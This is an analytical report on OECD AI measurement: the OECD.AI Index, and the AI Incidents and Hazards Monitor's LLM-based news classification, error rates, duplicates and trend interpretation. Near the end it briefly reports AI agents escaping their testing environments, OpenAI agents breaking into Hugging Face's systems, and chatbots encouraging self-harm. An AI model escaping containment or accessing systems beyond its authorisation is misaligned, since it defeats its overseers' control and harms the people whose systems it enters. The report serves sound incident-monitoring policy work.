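Levy Yeyati also found that the indexes often disagree. The average correlation among five leading indexes was 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and adding two newer ones lowered it to 0.33. Estonia ranked 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index but 32nd in the one from Tortoise Media, a British news company. Some disagreement is natural because the indexes cover different countries and measure different things, but even their innovation and research components had an average correlation of only 0.58.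 A government should therefore be wary of basing a budget on any single index.

The OECD says that its Index measures how far countries have carried out the AI Principles, not their readiness. The Principles ask governments to fund research and adapt their laws, so research output and new rules belong in the Index. This argument is fair for some components but weak for others. Recommendation 2.4, for instance, asks governments to teach people skills and support displaced workers, but a rich country can attract many foreign AI specialists without doing either.

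The criticism applies to only part of the Index. Papers, patents and sandboxes are the kind of formal output that Levy Yeyati had in mind, and a sandbox counts whether or not it has helped anyone. If the governance component draws on the policy database, it will also favour governments that report more of what they do. But the Index also measures actual use of AI by public bodies, and GPU clusters and software projects are at least signs of real activity. The Index relies less on general indicators than the Oxford Insights and IMF indexes, which Puerta Pereira criticises for using broad measures that are not specific to AI. The OECD describes all 28 of its indicators as AI-specific, although fibre-optic connections hardly fit that description.

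The OECD collects better data on AI use. In 2025, 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI, according to OECD figures reported by ITIF (2026), a US think tank. The share was over 75% among students and 14% among the oldest group. Among firms, 57.3% in information and communication technology used AI, compared with 19.1% in manufacturing, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Relying more on figures like these in the Index would reduce what a government can gain from a strategy it never carries out.

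The Index has no component for the five values-based principles, such as safety and accountability, which make up half of the OECD AI Principles. Even perfect data on AI use would not cover them. A country could therefore rank first in all five components while companies there sell unsafe or discriminatory AI systems.

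## AI incidents gathered from the news

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) covers cases in which AI systems have harmed people or could do so, which the OECD.AI Index leaves out. The OECD uses software to find these cases in news reports and publishes them within days. Neither governments nor developers decide which cases are included.

The news is an obvious place to start because there are few other public sources. The EU and California require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from 2027. But none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

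### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which came out in May 2024, separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen. An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which an AI system causes harm, either directly or indirectly. The cause can lie in how people developed the system, in how they used it or in a malfunction. The definition covers four kinds of harm:

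- (a) injuries and other damage to people's health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The OECD also drafted definitions of serious hazards, serious incidents and AI disasters.

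Two records dated 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show the difference between an incident and a hazard. In Canada, attackers used AI-assisted tools to break into government networks. The breach affected 4,600 people and organisations, compromised 125,000 documents and led to temporary shutdowns of public services. This was an incident because the use of AI had contributed to harm (b). In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority warned the banks and insurers it supervises that advances in AI could undermine the cryptography that protects the financial system. This was a hazard because a breach could cause harms (b) and (d) but none had occurred.

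The word "plausibly" allows many kinds of events to count as hazards. On the same day, AIM listed as a hazard a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit, partly because it might create space debris.

### A common form for reports

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out what an incident report should contain, so that authorities in different countries can compare reports. They began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, AIM and the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 that covered other important details.

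Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional. Leaving these optional makes reporting easier for victims, who may not know which model a product uses. But without those details, a regulator could not tell whether the same product keeps failing. Countries that adopt the framework can make more criteria mandatory.

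The OECD plans to use the framework for open submissions, which would let people report incidents to AIM directly. GPAI approved the framework in December 2024, but two years later the OECD was still developing the submission process.

The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM. These would help because AIM now relies heavily on allegations. For instance, parents from eight US states filed a lawsuit accusing Google of harming students' education with its Gemini AI tools, and AIM labelled it an incident. The automated explanation for the label refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". A ruling could settle whether the harm occurred, though probably long after the first news report.

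### How AIM finds and sorts events

In November 2024 the OECD replaced AIM's older machine-learning techniques with large language models, and it is relabelling earlier records to match. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps:

1. **Finding AI news.** Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
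2. **Sorting events.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. Both work from a summary of the event.
3. **Checking articles.** The models label each article in the event from its content. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and AIM drops it if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
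4. **Adding details.** Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as the country, type of harm and affected groups. It uses three articles from different outlets, which AIM selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. **Merging similar events.** AIM finds the ten existing records with the closest summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with the new one.

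To find the closest summaries, the software turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the summaries have little in common.

The third step can change an event's label. For example, GPT-4o might label an event with three articles an incident based on its summary. If the models then label one article an incident and the other two hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Full articles contain more information than a summary, so this should correct some mistakes. But every article counts equally. If one reporter confirms an injury and two others wrote earlier stories that mention only the danger, the event will be labeled a hazard even though someone was injured.

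AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. If a driverless car injures a pedestrian in March and the pedestrian sues in June, the articles about the lawsuit become a new event. The new event's summary is about a court case, so the fifth step may fail to match it with the crash, and AIM would then count one injury as two incidents. The OECD acknowledges that late articles are likely to become separate events.

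Duplicates can also appear within the four days. A second record dated 1 December combines the Canadian breach with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. AIM labelled this record an incident too, and in its explanation it counted entry into the simulated network as actual harm.

### Undocumented changes and unknown error rates

The methodology page gives two figures for AIM's daily output: around 10 incidents or hazards out of about 1,000 AI events, and an average of 30. The true figure for 2026 seems to be in between. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 15,355 records on 25 May 2026 and about 19,533 on 2 December, a net increase of about 22 a day. Some of that increase could come from relabelling old records.

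The page lists no changes to the method since November 2024, but it must have changed at least once since then, because OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025. The explanations attached to recent records also mention categories missing from the page, such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use".

The category for beneficial uses may be a correction. In May 2026, AIM applied the label "incident" to a Brazilian system that had reduced motorcycle accidents, on the grounds that harm reduction fitted the definition. It also applied the label "hazard" to a Spanish football league's plan to assess referees with AI. The new category should prevent mistakes like the Brazilian one. But if the OECD changes the categories without recording when, users cannot tell whether a rise or fall in the count reflects a change in actual events or in how the software classifies them.

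The OECD does not give error rates for the sorting either. *RiskNet* (2026) reports them for a comparable dataset of AI incidents in the news. In a test on 2,000 items, about 96% of those identified as risks were correct (precision), and about 97% of the real risks were found (recall).

Even a low false-positive rate matters because real incidents are rare in the news that AIM scans. Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards. If the models identify all 20 but also misclassify 1% of the other 980, they add about 10 false records, and about a third of the day's records are wrong.

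### Trends in the coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The paper tracks each theme's share of the coverage and finds increasing, declining and intermittent patterns. A theme's share can decline even as its number of reports grows. For example, if a theme goes from 10 reports out of 100 to 15 out of 300, its share halves.

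The incidents recorded in the AIID have shifted towards deliberate misuse. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

The OECD describes the overall trend in incidents in different ways. The OECD's *AI Incidents* refers to an "exponential increase in AI incidents" in the available data. In a January 2026 conference talk in Singapore, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but stable relative to all AI events in the news. By May, AIM's home page stated that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news.

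These statements can all be true if AI news overall has grown at least as fast as news about incidents. Dividing by all AI news sensibly adjusts for growing media interest, but the resulting share is a poor guide to safety, because more articles about product launches would lower it without making any product safer.

### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

The AIID also relies mostly on the news, but people submit and edit its reports. Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections in spring 2026:

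| | AIM | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| How reports arrive | Software searches the news | Contributors submit articles, legal filings and other material |
| Who decides what to include | Language models | Human editors |
| What counts | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible harm (hazards) | Alleged harm or near harm |
| Size | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (14,530 in total) | 1,460 incidents |

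AIM had ten times as many total records and six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. The database has since reached incident number 1,697, so it is also growing, but much more slowly.

A collection can return more records yet cover fewer separate cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among US users. AIM had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID had 12 matches, six of which were separate cases. Duplicates also distorted the trend in AIM, where matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025 while separate cases rose from one to three.

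This is one heavily reported topic, and AIM may do better on others, particularly outside the English-speaking world. The AIID depends on what its contributors happen to read, and 123 named people had supplied 84% of its submissions.

Researchers have dealt with AIM's weaknesses in different ways. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, left it out of their study of 499 incidents because software selects its records and it defines incidents more broadly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines AIM with the AIID and a third collection. It uses a language model to screen out hazards and unrelated events, then groups reports of the same incident, leaving 1,901 incidents. If a match is uncertain, the records stay separate, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident. This approach seems better than excluding AIM, since a broad automated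 search can find cases that volunteers miss.

### Why more incidents may not mean more danger

Even a list without errors or duplicates would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes three things: the amount of use during which harm could occur (exposure), how often that use causes harm, and how often anyone reports it. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

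An invented example shows how misleading the total can be:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of an AI system | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harms per 10,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported in the news | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |

The number of recorded incidents triples, but the total number of harms rises by only half and the harm per use halves. The last row alone doesn't show the total number of harms, which a health service would need to plan for victims, or the harm per use, which a regulator would need to check whether safeguards work.

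Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore increased, but the share of conversations with these failures fell from 60% to 33%.

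These estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and OpenAI measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations, so the shares are probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimated improvement also relies on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, a 32% chance that the trend was unclear and a 10% chance that both had risen.

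The method works less well for deliberate attacks. The researchers could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, both prominent in AIM, because nobody has a good measure of exposure. Attackers do not report how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unrecorded.

Reporting is also uneven. Before a harm can enter a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone else. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of cases passed each of these six stages, only about 12% would pass them all. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads online in English is much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

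### The OECD's reply and what policymakers need

The OECD accepts much of this criticism. It says that incidents in the media are "likely to be only a small subset", and describes AIM as "not the final product" and a "reality check" on its definitions. It does not verify the news articles. Between May and December 2026, it also changed AIM's subtitle from a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources" to a "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate. These caveats make clear that AIM is not a census of AI harm, but they are hard to reconcile with the OECD's own reference to an exponential increase in incidents.

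The news may cover only a very small share of the problems inside AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may not meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but AIM's whole collection had fewer than 20,000 records at the time.

Legal reporting duties do not reliably fill the gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI adds that the public learned about recent cases of this kind only through outside research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators.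 A news monitor can find such cases only after someone has disclosed them.

An OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 discusses agents that escaped their testing environments. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, who wrote it but do not speak for the OECD, explain that governments usually assess a risk by estimating its likelihood and severity. For many AI risks, governments can estimate neither with confidence, because there is little historical evidence, the models change quickly and tests do not always predict how a system will behave in use. The post links to AIM's record of the escapes. The record shows that such events occur, but estimating the probability of another escape would also require knowing how many agents were running and for how long.

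The paper recommends that governments also make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread. For this, one well-documented incident can be useful even if nobody knows how common such incidents are. Investigators would need to know how an agent got out, what it could reach and what stopped it. The common reporting framework has fields for how to reproduce an incident and what action people took afterwards, but both are optional, and AIM cannot yet accept reports that use them.
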